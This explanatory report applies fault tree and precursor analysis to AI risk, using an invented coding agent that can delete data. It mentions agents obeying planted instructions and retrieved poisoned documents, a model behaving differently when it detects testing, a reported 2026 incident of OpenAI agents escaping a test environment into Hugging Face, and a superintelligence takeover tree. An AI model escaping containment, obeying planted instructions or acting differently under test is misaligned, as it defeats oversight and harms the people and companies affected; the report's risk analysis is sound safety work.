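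Let a and b be the numbers of incidents with and without the cause, and c and d the numbers of uneventful tasks with and without it. The study estimates the odds ratio:

(a / b) / (c / d)

If the company randomly samples a fraction f of the uneventful tasks, it will find about f × c with the cause and f × d without it. Because f cancels in the ratio, a small sample gives the same ratio, on average, as the full logs. If the company draws 400 uneventful tasks and finds that staff skipped approval on 200 of them, the odds ratio is (80/20) / (200/200), or 4. This compares odds instead of probabilities, but when failures are rare, the odds ratio almost equals the ratio of probabilities.

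Because the fraction cancels, the study gives no absolute risk. The company would get the same counts of 80, 20, 200 and 200 whether its incidents came from a million tasks or a hundred million, but the risk without approval would be 16 in 100,000 in the first case and 0.16 in 100,000 in the second. A company that knows its total number of tasks can calculate the absolute risk. An outsider who has only the incident reports cannot estimate even the relative risk, because the reports contain no controls.

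The estimate of 4 is also imprecise. The usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2.4 to 6.8. An unlimited number of controls would narrow it only to about 2.5 to 6.5, because most of the uncertainty comes from having just 20 incidents with approval in place.

The choice of controls matters more than their number. They must come from tasks that would have entered the collection if they had gone wrong. If the incidents date from this year and the controls from last year, before the company tightened its approval rule, the comparison measures the effect of the rule change as well as the risk. The analyst should also use the same method for both groups to determine whether staff skipped approval, preferably checking logs without knowing how the task ended, because investigators search harder for a lapse when they know there was an accident. The analyst can account for the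 difference between production tasks and other tasks by matching each incident with uneventful tasks of the same kind.

### Two measures of importance

Fault tree analysts rank basic events using both the probability of a basic event given the top event and the probability of the top event given a basic event. Fussell-Vesely importance is the probability that, given the top event, at least one minimal cut set containing the basic event has occurred. For rare events, the analyst sums the probabilities of the minimal cut sets that contain the basic event and divides by the sum for all minimal cut sets. In the coding-agent tree, misreading the task has an importance of 1.0/1.2, or 83%, which is also the share of the risk that would disappear if the agent never misread the task.

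Risk achievement worth is the factor by which the risk would rise if the basic event were certain to happen. For the failure of human approval, this factor is 10.

| Basic event | Fussell-Vesely importance | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|
| Agent misreads the task | 83% | about 1,700 |
| Agent follows a planted instruction | 17% | about 1,700 |
| Human approval fails | 100% | 10 |
| Backup fails | 100% | 50 |

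In this tree, Bayes' theorem converts one column into the other. An event's risk achievement worth is its Fussell-Vesely importance divided by its probability, for example 0.83/0.0005 for misreading. This works because any of these events that accompanies a loss also helps cause it, except in the negligible case where the agent makes both errors on one task. In other trees, an event may accompany an accident without contributing to it, as when the public at the Utrecht lock was inattentive on the day the electricity failed. Counting how often the event was present at accidents then overstates its importance.

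Planted instructions look like a minor problem with an importance of 17%, and a collection of past losses would give the same impression, since about one loss in six would involve them. Their risk achievement worth is high because they are rare under the invented figures. If the company gave the agent access to thousands of untrusted web pages, planted instructions might become much more common, and past losses would be a poor guide to their share of future losses.

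Risk achievement worth uses the current average risk as its baseline, while the factor of 4 in the approval case compares tasks without approval to tasks with it. If staff now skip approval on half of all tasks, and the association is causal, skipping it on every task would multiply the overall risk by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6.

### What a near miss adds

A company may have few or no losses to study but many events that could have led to one. In the coding-agent tree, suppose the agent issued a destructive command, a reviewer approved it and the backup worked. No one lost any data, but after the approval the conditional probability of loss was 1 in 50, the chance that the backup would fail. For a command that the reviewer stopped, the conditional probability is 0.1 × 0.02, or 1 in 500, because both the reviewer and the backup would have had to fail.

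At 100,000 tasks a month, the invented figures imply 60 destructive commands, 6 approvals and 0.12 losses. The company will probably see no loss in a given month, which alone is little evidence of the loss rate. But it should see about six approved commands, and it can multiply that count by the 1 in 50 chance that an approved command causes a loss. This lets it estimate expected losses without waiting many months to count actual ones.

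The company should score either all 60 commands at 1 in 500 or only the six that reviewers approved at 1 in 50. If it added scores for the 54 commands that reviewers stopped to those for the six approvals, the total would be about 0.23, almost twice the correct figure. The score of 1 in 500 already allows for the chance that a reviewer approves the command.

Near misses also help estimate a probability the tree needs, which is how likely human approval is to fail given a destructive command. Reviewers approved six of 60 such commands, so the estimate is 10%. Losses alone can't provide this estimate, because approval failed in all of them. The company can calculate it only if it records the commands that reviewers stopped as well as those they approved.

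The last barrier is harder to estimate this way. The 1 in 50 figure comes from the tree, and six successful restores are weak evidence for it. A backup that failed one time in ten would still have a better than even chance of working six times in a row. If the backup is much worse than the company believes, every near miss will receive too low a score.

Scoring an event this way means ignoring the fact that the last barrier held. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* uses the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama to show why this is worthwhile. Workers had little time to improvise the repairs that prevented damage to the reactor core, and they relied on equipment that the plant did not test as thoroughly as its safety systems. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later estimated that another fire disabling as much equipment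 would have a 39% chance of causing core damage.

### How the NRC scores real events

Since 1979, the NRC has run a programme for scoring precursors, which are events that could have formed part of a chain leading to core damage. A committee reviewing the Reactor Safety Study had recommended in 1978 that the agency apply the study's methods to events as they occurred, and the Three Mile Island accident made the work urgent. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, reports that the first analysts reviewed about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. There were so few accidents to count that the analysts could hardly have estimated the frequency of severe core damage directly, so they used the precursors to estimate it at 2.3 per 1,000 years of reactor operation.

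The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the current method, which has three stages.

1. Idaho National Laboratory screens the reports that plant operators must file, against criteria such as a loss of outside power or the failure of a safety system. This removes about 85% of them.
2. An NRC analyst examines the rest and often rules out more with a simple calculation based on pessimistic assumptions.
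3. For the remaining events, the analyst adjusts a risk model of the plant, made up of event trees and fault trees, to match what happened, and calculates the probability of core damage. Equipment that failed counts as failed, while equipment that worked keeps its usual chance of failing. A second analyst checks the work, and the plant's operator has 30 days to comment on any event that qualifies as a precursor.

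The programme scores an event the plant had to respond to, such as a reactor shutdown or a loss of outside power, by the conditional probability of core damage given that event. It scores a fault in equipment that was not needed at the time by the increase in the probability of core damage while the fault lasted. For the coding agent, the second measure would apply if a backup turned out to have been broken for a day. At about 3,300 tasks a day, the chance of an irrecoverable loss that day would have risen from 0.4% to about 18%, even if the agent never issued a destructive command.

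Analysts also search for faults that overlapped. If a diesel generator fails its monthly test, it may have been unable to run since the last successful test, and the plant's second generator may have been out for maintenance for five of those days. Scoring each fault separately would miss the days when neither generator was available.

An event with a score of at least 1 in a million is a precursor. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* calls a precursor important at 1 in 10,000 and significant at 1 in 1,000, and the agency reports significant precursors to Congress. At many plants, the threshold for a precursor is higher for events that the plant had to respond to, to screen out ordinary shutdowns. For example, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana scored 6 in a million, below that plant's threshold of 18 in a million, so it did not count as a precursor (Hunter,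 2025, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). Of 165 event reports in 2024, 24 went to an analyst and nine described precursors. An inspection identified one more precursor.

### The storm at Duane Arnold

On 10 August 2020, a windstorm cut off outside power to the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa. Its two emergency diesel generators started and the core was unharmed. The NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2021) put the conditional probability of core damage at 8 in 10,000. The NRC (2021) explained in a notice to the industry that most of this probability came from the possibility that both generators and two of the plant's cooling systems would fail together.

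The score depended heavily on which barriers the analysts counted. At the NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho*, staff presented a preliminary score of 1 in 1,000, which gave no credit for restoring outside power within 24 hours. That score would have made the storm a significant precursor, but the final score fell just short. *Fukushima 10 years later*, published by the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear, quotes the physicist Edwin Lyman as saying that the final analysis put the risk at nearly 1% without credit for FLEX, the portable pumps and generators that US plants acquired after the Fukushima accident. The storm and the plant's response were the same in every version, so the more than tenfold range comes from judgements about equipment that the event did not test.

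### Criticisms of precursor scoring

Sattison warns against inferring long-term risk trends from the programme's reports. The NRC changed its selection criteria several times and made its risk models more detailed, so a fall in the number of precursors might reflect safer plants or different analysis. In 1987, for instance, 30 of the 63 precursors scored below 1 in a million, and the programme began excluding such events from the main count.

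In 1990 the programme listed 28 precursors and left another 53 potentially significant events without a score because they were impractical to analyse or too poorly documented. Most of the plant models still leave out fires and floods that start inside the plant, so analysts have to judge those risks with whatever other information they can find.

Sattison also regrets that Three Mile Island led the programme to focus on how close each event came to disaster, at the expense of how often each kind of event occurs. A frequent event with a modest score can contribute as much risk as a rare one with a high score. But a simple count of precursors can also mislead, because it ignores their severity. Hunter found that two of the 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024 accounted for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of those two carried more than 60 times as much risk as each of the others.

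The programme also provides what an NRC report calls a "partial check" on the scenarios in its risk models. If a worrying event does not fit in a model, the model is probably incomplete. This check requires no probabilities, and it may be the most useful part of the method to copy for AI systems, whose fault trees have been tested far less than those of reactors.

Copying the rest would take a risk model for each type of plant and a steady supply of reports, both of which the NRC had from the start or soon after. US law requires plant operators to report any failure of a safety function, and the NRC keeps resident inspectors at each plant who would notice an unreported failure. Sattison describes compliance as "virtually absolute".

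### What AI incident records leave out

No collection of AI incidents has comparable coverage. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, describes a database of more than 750 incidents, which its editors compiled from over 3,000 outside reports, mainly news stories, legal claims and other public documents. An incident therefore enters the database only if someone noticed the harm, connected it with AI and made it public.

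Experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues report on worried about this selection, and about developers who publicise successes and keep quiet about failures. Selection does more damage if it favours particular causes. If the public learns of one incident in ten regardless of cause, the total is far too low but the proportions are right. If incidents with a skipped approval are twice as likely to become public, perhaps because they make a better story, the true odds behind the invented 80 to 20 are only 2 to 1. The factor of 4 should then be 2, but no one could detect the error from the published incidents.

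The records also lack detail. Reports often establish that an incident occurred without describing which tools the AI system used or what it was able to do. Paeth and colleagues found that many entries on self-driving cars lacked any technical detail that would distinguish one crash from another, so investigators had grouped them together. The editors have proposed treating repeated failures of the same system with the same cause as "variants" of one incident. This makes the database easier to use, but an entry may then represent one crash or thousands of bad translations, so analysts can't determine the number of failures by counting entries.

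Exposure is uncertain even for widely covered incidents. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues could not establish exactly when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use, or when the harm ended, since some families lost their children to foster care. Without those dates, nobody can say how many decisions the system made while it was faulty.

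Past failures can also be hard to attribute to AI. Paeth and colleagues accept that in some cases no one will ever know whether the harm would have occurred without the AI system's behaviour. Systems that track software vulnerabilities usually don't record whether AI helped in an attack, even when other sources confirm that it did. Jackson and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as AI becomes a routine part of cyberattacks, because attacks without AI will become hard to identify. Analysts need those attacks as a baseline to estimate how much AI adds to the risk. Jackson and colleagues suggest that experiments with recruited participants may eventually be the only way to get one.

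Estimates of harm also vary widely between sources, which makes it difficult to check whether a risk model would have predicted past losses correctly (backtesting).

The largest gap is in near misses. The AI Incident Database accepts "near harm" events, and an early entry concerns Uber's self-driving cars running red lights on public streets, where other people could see them. But if a reviewer stops a destructive command, or a backup restores the data an hour later, usually only the company knows. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, note that most of the top contributors to the database come from civil society. They argue that such databases need support from industry and government to contribute much to safety.

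### What reporting rules could change

By November 2025, according to Wei and Heim, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted rules that require incident reports specifically for general-purpose AI. Even these rules may reveal little. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) reports that California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or require that the lessons be regularly shared with other developers. The public learned of this and similar incidents through voluntary disclosures, outside researchers and government evaluators.

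GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also wants regulators to require independent investigations of the most serious cases, make it easier to trace an action to a particular agent and specify the data that developers must preserve. These changes would help with several of the gaps above, because more incidents would be recorded, investigators would have more detail on each, and analysts would see cases in which a barrier worked.

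Paeth and colleagues expect some facts to remain missing under any reporting regime, even a compulsory one. Logs may fail to capture what matters, and someone may corrupt or delete them. A customer may also have altered the system in ways the developer does not know about.

Companies may also report less candidly if they expect a penalty. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems both hold companies responsible and help them learn. US aviation separates the two by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collect voluntary safety reports and guarantee anonymity to those who submit them. GovAI proposes trialling safe harbour arrangements that would give some protection to developers who report early and openly.

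None of GovAI's seven recommendations, as listed, explicitly asks developers to report exposure (the number of tasks their agents performed), although the rules on preserving data could include it. A regulator that received reports of every near miss but not the number of tasks could see which failures were alike and perhaps which barriers had held, but it could not tell whether a developer with twice as many near misses as its competitor had a more dangerous agent or twice as many customers. Developers already count tasks for billing, so this number should be among the easiest to add to a report.

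## Building the tree for a system not yet released

Before releasing a new AI system, a developer cannot calculate an incident rate from real use, because it has no incidents to count and no tasks outside its own tests. The developer can still decide what the fault tree will contain. This requires choosing the top event, the boundary of the system, the level of detail and the barriers, in that order, because each choice limits the next.

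Analysts of AI systems, like those of ordinary machines, must agree on the top event before building the tree. *Automated fault tree learning from continuous-valued sensor data* (2022) describes this step for domestic heaters. A general-purpose AI system has far more functions than a heater, so the analyst must first say which use the tree covers.

### The top event

The top event of a prospective tree needs to specify the harm, the use and the period. Suppose the maker of the invented coding agent plans to sell a new version to 1,000 companies. A usable top event is "within 30 days of release, the agent, while maintaining software connected to a customer's production database, deletes records that the customer cannot restore within 24 hours". "The agent causes data loss" is too vague about the harm and omits the use and the period. The 24-hour limit settles whether a slow recovery counts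 as a loss. The stated use excludes customers who only let the agent write code in an isolated test environment.

The definition must also specify whose loss counts. If each customer gives the agent 100,000 tasks a month, the earlier figures imply an 11% chance that a given customer suffers a loss in the first month. Across 1,000 customers, they imply about 120 losses, so at least one is practically certain and would remain so if the developer halved the risk. "At least one customer loses data" is therefore a poor top event for this decision. The developer would do better to estimate the probability for one customer or the expected number of losses.

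The design of the tree also depends on the decision it will inform. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe expected to need different risk models for different questions. A model for judging whether a system has crossed a risk threshold must be clear about what the threshold means, while a model for choosing between safeguards must accurately represent how each safeguard works.

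### The boundary

A language model by itself only produces text, so it cannot delete anything. If the system boundary includes only the model, the tree has to stop at an event such as "the model writes a destructive command", which happens in 6 of every 10,000 tasks under the invented figures. If the boundary also includes the tools, the reviewer and the backup, the tree can continue to the loss of data, which happens in 1.2 of every million tasks, a rate 500 times lower for the same model. Jackson and colleagues draw the boundary around the whole system, including its tools, scaffolding and interfaces.

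A wide boundary includes events that the developer does not control. Customers employ the reviewers and maintain the backups, and an average can hide large differences between customers. If 5% of customers have no backup at all, their risk per task is 50 times that of the others, and they will suffer about 72% of the losses. The developer could require a working backup before customers use the agent on production data, but the estimate would then apply only to customers who comply.

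A boundary that is too narrow can also leave out failures caused by the interaction of two systems. In Tempe, Volvo's emergency braking was off because Uber's driving system was on. An analyst who drew a tree for either system alone could easily have overlooked this.

### How far to break events down

Analysts can usually break hardware down into parts with known failure rates and combine those rates. A power grid, for example, splits into generators, lines and transformers. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) argues that modern AI does not divide up in this way, since a neural network has no comparable parts. Fine-tuning or a new release can also change how an AI system behaves, and the system may find ways of meeting its objective that its designers did not anticipate.

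The analyst can divide "the agent misreads the task" by kind of request or kind of mistake, but not by component. Such a split is worthwhile if the resulting events have different barriers, remedies or evidence. Misreadings and planted instructions differ in all three, so they are worth separating, but there is probably no reason to separate misreadings of requests about two similar databases.

Adding events makes a tree harder to quantify, because each one needs a probability and the number of pairs that might depend on each other grows quickly, from 10 pairs among five events to 45 among ten. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants doubted whether the available data justify complex models, which can give a false impression of accuracy. A first tree is likely to be more useful with a handful of events that the developer can measure than with fifty whose probabilities it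 has to guess.

### Which barriers to include

The tree should include a safeguard only if it will be working on the day of release and can stop the chain of events being analyzed. If the developer has only planned the safeguard, the analyst can draw the tree both with and without it.

It helps to calculate the result with no barriers and then add them one at a time. For the coding agent, human approval reduces 600 destructive commands per million tasks to 60, and the backup leaves 1.2 permanent losses. Most of the claimed safety therefore depends on people and equipment outside the model.

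A fault tree can count the protection from the model's safety training twice. If the developer measured the rate of destructive commands on the trained model, that rate already includes the effect of the training. Adding "the model fails to refuse" as a separate barrier failure would count that effect again.

### What a basic event means for a learned component

*Maintenance of Smart Buildings using Fault Trees* (2018) defines basic events in the conventional way, as spontaneous events that represent component failures. That definition suits a pump that seizes up. But a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training and not from explicit rules, can produce a wrong output when nothing is broken, and the same component may work correctly on a different input.

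An AI system's error rate depends on the inputs people give it. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022) demonstrate this in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* with a model that outlines the liver in CT scans. The model did well on the test images, but its outline became clearly worse when they altered an image so slightly that a person would hardly notice. They had calculated the alteration to cause an error, so the result is little evidence of how often errors occur in a clinic. It does show that a model with a good average score on test images can still make serious errors on very similar images.

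If the analyst can divide the inputs into conditions that don't overlap, the overall rate of a wrong output is

P(wrong) = sum over all conditions of P(condition) × P(wrong given condition)

Suppose 2% of requests to the coding agent are ambiguous, and the agent issues a destructive command by mistake on 2% of those and on 0.01% of clear requests. The overall rate is 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0001, or about 5 in 10,000, the figure in the original tree. If 10% of a new customer's requests are ambiguous, the rate rises to about 21 in 10,000, even though the agent hasn't changed.

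Whether a wrong output does harm depends on the context. A command that deletes every record in a database is a disaster in production but a minor nuisance in a test copy. The basic event has to specify the context, or the tree needs a separate event for the context.

Analysts can describe the failure of a learned component in at least three ways.

| Description | Example for the coding agent | Advantage | Drawback |
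|---|---|---|---|
| Error type | Agent misreads the task | Suggests what to fix | Has no fixed rate until someone specifies the inputs |
| Operating condition | Request is ambiguous | Can be counted in ordinary use | Is not a failure, so it needs a conditional probability of error |
| Violated requirement | Agent deletes records that the request did not cover | Can be checked in logs without guessing the cause | Misses harm that the requirements do not forbid |

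In a tree for an unreleased system, the most useful basic event is usually a condition combined with a violated requirement. Error types work better for finding branches and choosing remedies. Rewriting the coding agent's two errors as such combinations gives three branches, and the probability in each branch is the product of two figures.

```
Agent issues a command that deletes records outside the request
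└─ OR
   ├─ AND
   │  ├─ Request is ambiguous                          2 in 100
   │  └─ Agent breaks the requirement, given that      2 in 100
   ├─ AND
   │  ├─ Request is clear                              98 in 100
   │  └─ Agent breaks the requirement, given that      1 in 10,000
   └─ AND
      ├─ Agent reads a planted instruction             1 in 1,000
      └─ Agent obeys it, given that                    1 in 10
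```

The total is still about 6 in 10,000. The advantage is that the first figure in each branch describes the customers and their surroundings, while the second mainly describes the agent. A developer has to estimate the first from how people are likely to use the agent, but can measure the second in tests before release.

### Trees for cars and clinics

Published examples of such trees are scattered across industries. Martinez, Eguia and colleagues (2023) surveyed fault trees and FMECA (a version of FMEA that also ranks failures by how critical they are) for systems with AI components in *Fault Tree Analysis and Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*. They found 24 primary sources, covering a wide variety of safety-critical uses, and concluded that the field needed more evidence from evaluations of the proposed methods.

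Dai and Kantarci (2025) give a detailed example in *Advancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Their top event is a collision involving an autonomous vehicle during 10,000 hours of operation. The tree has 29 basic events, which they took from the vehicle's architecture, earlier literature and expert opinion. Most are error types, such as failing to detect an object or planning the wrong path, but some are conditions, such as weather. Any one of 18 events is enough to cause a collision. Three pairs of perception errors also form minimal cut sets, as does the failure of all five kinds of sensor together.

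Dai and Kantarci use the tree to divide a risk budget. They start from a limit of 100 failures per billion hours. The car industry's safety standard sets this limit for random hardware faults at one of its integrity levels, but they apply it to hardware and software together. They then assign failure rates to the basic events at random, subject to that total, and convert the tree into a Bayesian network to refine them. The resulting rates are targets for designers and do not come from measurements of any car.

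They identify the perception system as the largest contributor, with 46 of the 100 failures. This mostly reflects how they drew the tree. Eight of the 18 single-event causes belong to perception, so dividing the 100 failures randomly among the causes would give it about 44 on average. If they had merged a few of the perception errors or split the steering failure into several events, the ranking could have changed.

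The target for misclassifying an object is about one failure in 150 million hours, yet Uber's system changed its classification of a single pedestrian several times in under five seconds. The target makes sense only for misclassifications that end in a collision. The tree leaves out the context that determines whether one does, such as whether anyone is in the car's path and whether the car brakes anyway. In the Tempe tree, by contrast, unstable classification led to a death only in combination with several other events.

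The gate for the sensors has a similar problem. It is an AND gate, so a car that loses its cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) still counts as safe if its satellite positioning or motion sensor works. *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams* (2023) describes a gate that would fit better, whose output occurs when at least a chosen number of its inputs occur. An analyst could use it for the sensors that detect obstacles and treat the two that locate the car separately.

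*Quantitative fault tree analysis (qFTA) for autonomous systems* (2024), a conference presentation by the autonomous-systems safety company Edge Case Research, starts from operating conditions instead. It focuses on how the whole system responds to its environment and leaves internal faults to other safety work. Edge Case Research considers a single failure probability adequate for hardware but not for software or learned components. For each basic event, it proposes collecting the times between violations of a requirement, in simulation and on the road. Two object detectors might each fail ten times in 100 hours, one at regular intervals and the other all within one foggy hour. They would have the same average failure rate but different distributions of times between failures.

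Software then draws values from these distributions and passes them up through the gates to obtain a distribution for the top event. Engineers can do this separately with simulated and real data, and investigate the parts of the tree where the two disagree most. After release, they can compare the same measurements with data from vehicles in service. Edge Case Research presented this as a proposal, without worked results, and acknowledged that the method depends on the quality of the trees, which may omit conditions that nobody knows about. There is also no clear rule for how much disagreement between simulation and reality is acceptable.

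The medical example by Mercolli and colleagues is older and simpler. In its generic workflow, software marks possible tumours on a scan and physicians decide on the treatment. The top event is that a patient receives the wrong treatment. One path to this event passes through an AND gate, which requires both that the software's output is wrong and that the physicians do not notice.

Mercolli and colleagues paired the tree with a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which scores each failure from 1 to 10 for how often it occurs, how severe it is and how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the three scores. Lack of robustness in the model scored 240 (3 × 8 × 10), twice the next-highest score. They say the scores are illustrative and should not be reused for a real clinic. The FMEA identified the model as the weakest step, and the fault tree showed that a clinic could stop the model's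 errors at the physicians' review. They advise against relying on that review alone and recommend that the clinic also test the model periodically on its own images, including corrupted ones, and retest it after every software update.

For a real clinic, an analyst might have to split the physicians' event into one for false alarms and one for missed tumours, as with human approval of the coding agent's two errors. A physician who checks each mark on the scan will probably catch a false alarm more often than a tumour the software failed to mark.

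### A tree for an outcome with no record

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for something that, unlike accidents in cars and clinics, has never happened. In their scenario, people build an AI that can repeatedly improve itself until it becomes a superintelligence, far more intelligent than humans in every respect. It then gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world and uses it to cause a global catastrophe. For the catastrophe to occur, all six conditions at the top of the tree must hold.

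```
Superintelligence causes a global catastrophe
└─ AND
   ├─ It gains a decisive advantage over humanity
   │  └─ AND
   │     ├─ Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible
   │     ├─ Someone builds an AI that can begin the process
   │     └─ Containment fails
   └─ It acts unsafely
      └─ AND
         ├─ Human attempts to make its goals safe fail
         ├─ It does not make its own goals safe
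         └─ Nothing deters it from acting unsafely
```

Barrett and Baum based their tree's structure on published arguments and added possible interventions, such as boards to review risky research, next to the events they might influence. Someone who doubts the scenario can use the tree to point to the condition they think will not hold, and someone who supports a safety measure can show which branch it would affect.

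Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities and treated every event as true or false. Some of the conditions would be difficult to quantify even in principle. For example, whether self-improvement can lead to superintelligence is a fact no one yet knows, so a probability for it would express a degree of belief, not a frequency. They also deliberately left open what counts as a global catastrophe, and their top event has no time limit. Anyone who wanted to calculate a probability from the tree would have to define the catastrophe and set a time limit.

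The diagram labels some gates "AND/OR?" because researchers disagree about whether one successful measure would be enough to make the AI's goals safe or whether all are needed. One of these gates joins the failures of four measures that people could build in before self-improvement begins. If each measure had a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of overall failure would be 1 in 10,000 with an AND gate and 34% with an OR gate. Barrett and Baum suggest calculating the result for each possibility and perhaps giving each a probability. Because the results can differ this much, it would be wiser to report them separately as well as any average.

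Several branches end in a catch-all such as "other seed AI" or "other failure". These allow for causes the list may have missed, but they are too vague for the analyst to measure or prevent.

### Searching for branches before drawing gates

Analysts can reduce what is left to the catch-alls by searching systematically before they draw any gates. Dai and Kantarci began with the parts of a car, Mercolli and colleagues with the steps of a clinical process, and Barrett and Baum with the literature. Wisakanto and colleagues instead begin with the characteristics of the AI system, which they call aspects, and sort them into four categories:

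- capabilities, or what the system can do, such as writing database commands
- domain knowledge, such as how companies organise their backups
- affordances, meaning the inputs, permissions and surroundings that let it act, such as a password for the production database
- impact domains, the parts of life where harm would occur, such as a customer's business

Each category divides into groups, then aspects, then clusters of hazards, then individual hazards. The upper levels are meant to give broad coverage, but the lowest contain only examples, which assessors must extend for their own system by drawing on incident databases, specialists and catalogues from other fields. For example, an entry on phishing in a catalogue of cyberattacks might suggest that an AI system could write deceptive messages tailored to each victim.

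Assessors then look for hazards using three exercises, including bottleneck analysis and aspect interaction analysis. In bottleneck analysis, they imagine one aspect at a time at the highest level plausible for the system and hold the others constant. For example, if the coding agent's permissions were as broad as any customer might make them, it could delete the backups as well as the data. In aspect interaction analysis, they look for harm that is possible only when two aspects combine. For example, permission to delete backups is more dangerous in an agent that also knows where companies keep them.

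The remaining exercise separates incompetence, where the system fails at something people want, from competence, where it succeeds at something they don't want. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence to cause the greater harm and note that ordinary accuracy tests tend to miss it. The two can also combine. If asked to free up disk space, the coding agent might competently find and delete the largest files without realising that they were the only backups. The original tree doesn't cover this event, because the agent understood the request and no attacker was involved. If the production data is later lost for any reason, the 1 in 50 chance of a failed backup no longer applies.

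The search produces hazards and possible chains of events, which the analyst still has to turn into gates. In one example from Wisakanto and colleagues, an AI system adds outside documents to its knowledge base. An attacker supplies a document with hidden instructions, and the system later retrieves it and sends private data to a stranger. Working backwards from the leak, the analyst would join these steps with an AND gate and then ask what else could have caused each one. For example, an employee might have added the document, so that step needs an OR gate below it. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend also tracing the chain forwards, for example with an event tree.

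This approach gives up depth for breadth. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. A developer that already knows which harm it is worried about may not need to search all four categories in full, and could examine only the aspects that might plausibly lead to that harm. The categories overlap by design, so the same event can turn up more than once. For example, the coding agent's access to backups might appear both as an affordance and as part of a hazard under database skills. The analyst should merge duplicates before placing them under an OR gate, because adding their probabilities would count the same risk twice.

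## Putting numbers on the basic events

The basic events in the coding-agent tree need different kinds of evidence. A developer can test the agent before release to measure how often it misreads a task. Backups fail for reasons that have little to do with the agent, so the developer can take that rate from records of existing systems. No records show how often attackers will plant instructions for an unreleased agent, so the developer has to ask people who know how attackers work for an estimate. An AND gate multiplies the probabilities of its inputs, so one bad estimate can make the result wrong even if the others are accurate.

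### What a clean test proves

Suppose the developer gives the agent 3,000 ordinary maintenance tasks in a copy of a production system, and the agent never issues a destructive command. Dividing zero failures by 3,000 gives a failure rate of zero, which nobody should enter in a fault tree. It is more useful to ask how high the rate could be without making such a clean result surprising. If the agent fails with probability p on each task, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in n tasks is

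(1 − p)^n

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 3,000 tasks, the bound is 1 in 1,000, which is not a best estimate. An agent that misreads 5 tasks in 10,000, as in the invented tree, would still have a 22% chance of passing all 3,000.

The test tasks contained no planted instructions, so the bound applies only to misreadings. With 1 in 1,000 in place of the original 5 in 10,000, the tree gives

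(0.001 + 0.0001) × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0000022

At 100,000 tasks a month, this raises the expected losses from 0.12 to 0.22. The estimate rises even though the test found no failures, because the original figure assumed a lower failure rate than 3,000 tasks can establish. The developer would need about 6,000 tasks without a failure to support the original figure.

Testing the whole system at once would be far harder, because the developer would need about 2.5 million tasks without a loss to show directly that the agent causes no more than 1.2 losses per million tasks. The tree lets the developer test each part separately, but every part then needs its own evidence. Six successful restores, as in the earlier near-miss example, give an upper bound of 39% for the backup's failure rate. Lowering that bound to 1 in 50 would take about 150 successful restores in a row. Entering both upper bounds, 39%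 for the backup and 1 in 1,000 for misreadings, gives 4.3 expected losses a month. That is too pessimistic, since the two rates are unlikely to both be at their upper bounds, but it shows that the backup needs testing more urgently than the agent.

The bound also depends on the test tasks resembling real ones. If the developer tested only clear requests, the agent would have a 74% chance of passing all 3,000 at the earlier error rate of 1 in 10,000. But the customer whose requests are 10% ambiguous would see an error rate of 21 in 10,000, twice the upper bound calculated from those tests.

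Repetition can make a test look larger than it is. If the developer runs 30 different tasks 100 times each, and the agent either always or never fails on a given task, the test amounts to 30 trials and the bound is about 10%.

A model may also detect that it is being tested, perhaps because the customer names in the database are obviously made up, and behave differently. More tests of the same kind would then lower the calculated bound without providing evidence about real use. Replaying tasks that customers gave an earlier version of the model, in a faithful copy of their systems, would make both problems less likely, though it cannot rule them out.

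### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

The upper bound is based only on whether the agent failed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) also use how close a model came to failing. They point out that developers test language models on hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use answer billions a day. A query that produces a harmless answer in a test may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability, and estimate it either by running the query many times or by computing the probability that the model assigns to a particular text.

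The forecast comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores roughly follow a straight line:

log(fraction of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

The line's parameters, a and b, are fitted to the ten highest scores in the test. Extending the line to a fraction of 1 in n gives a forecast of the score of the worst query among n.

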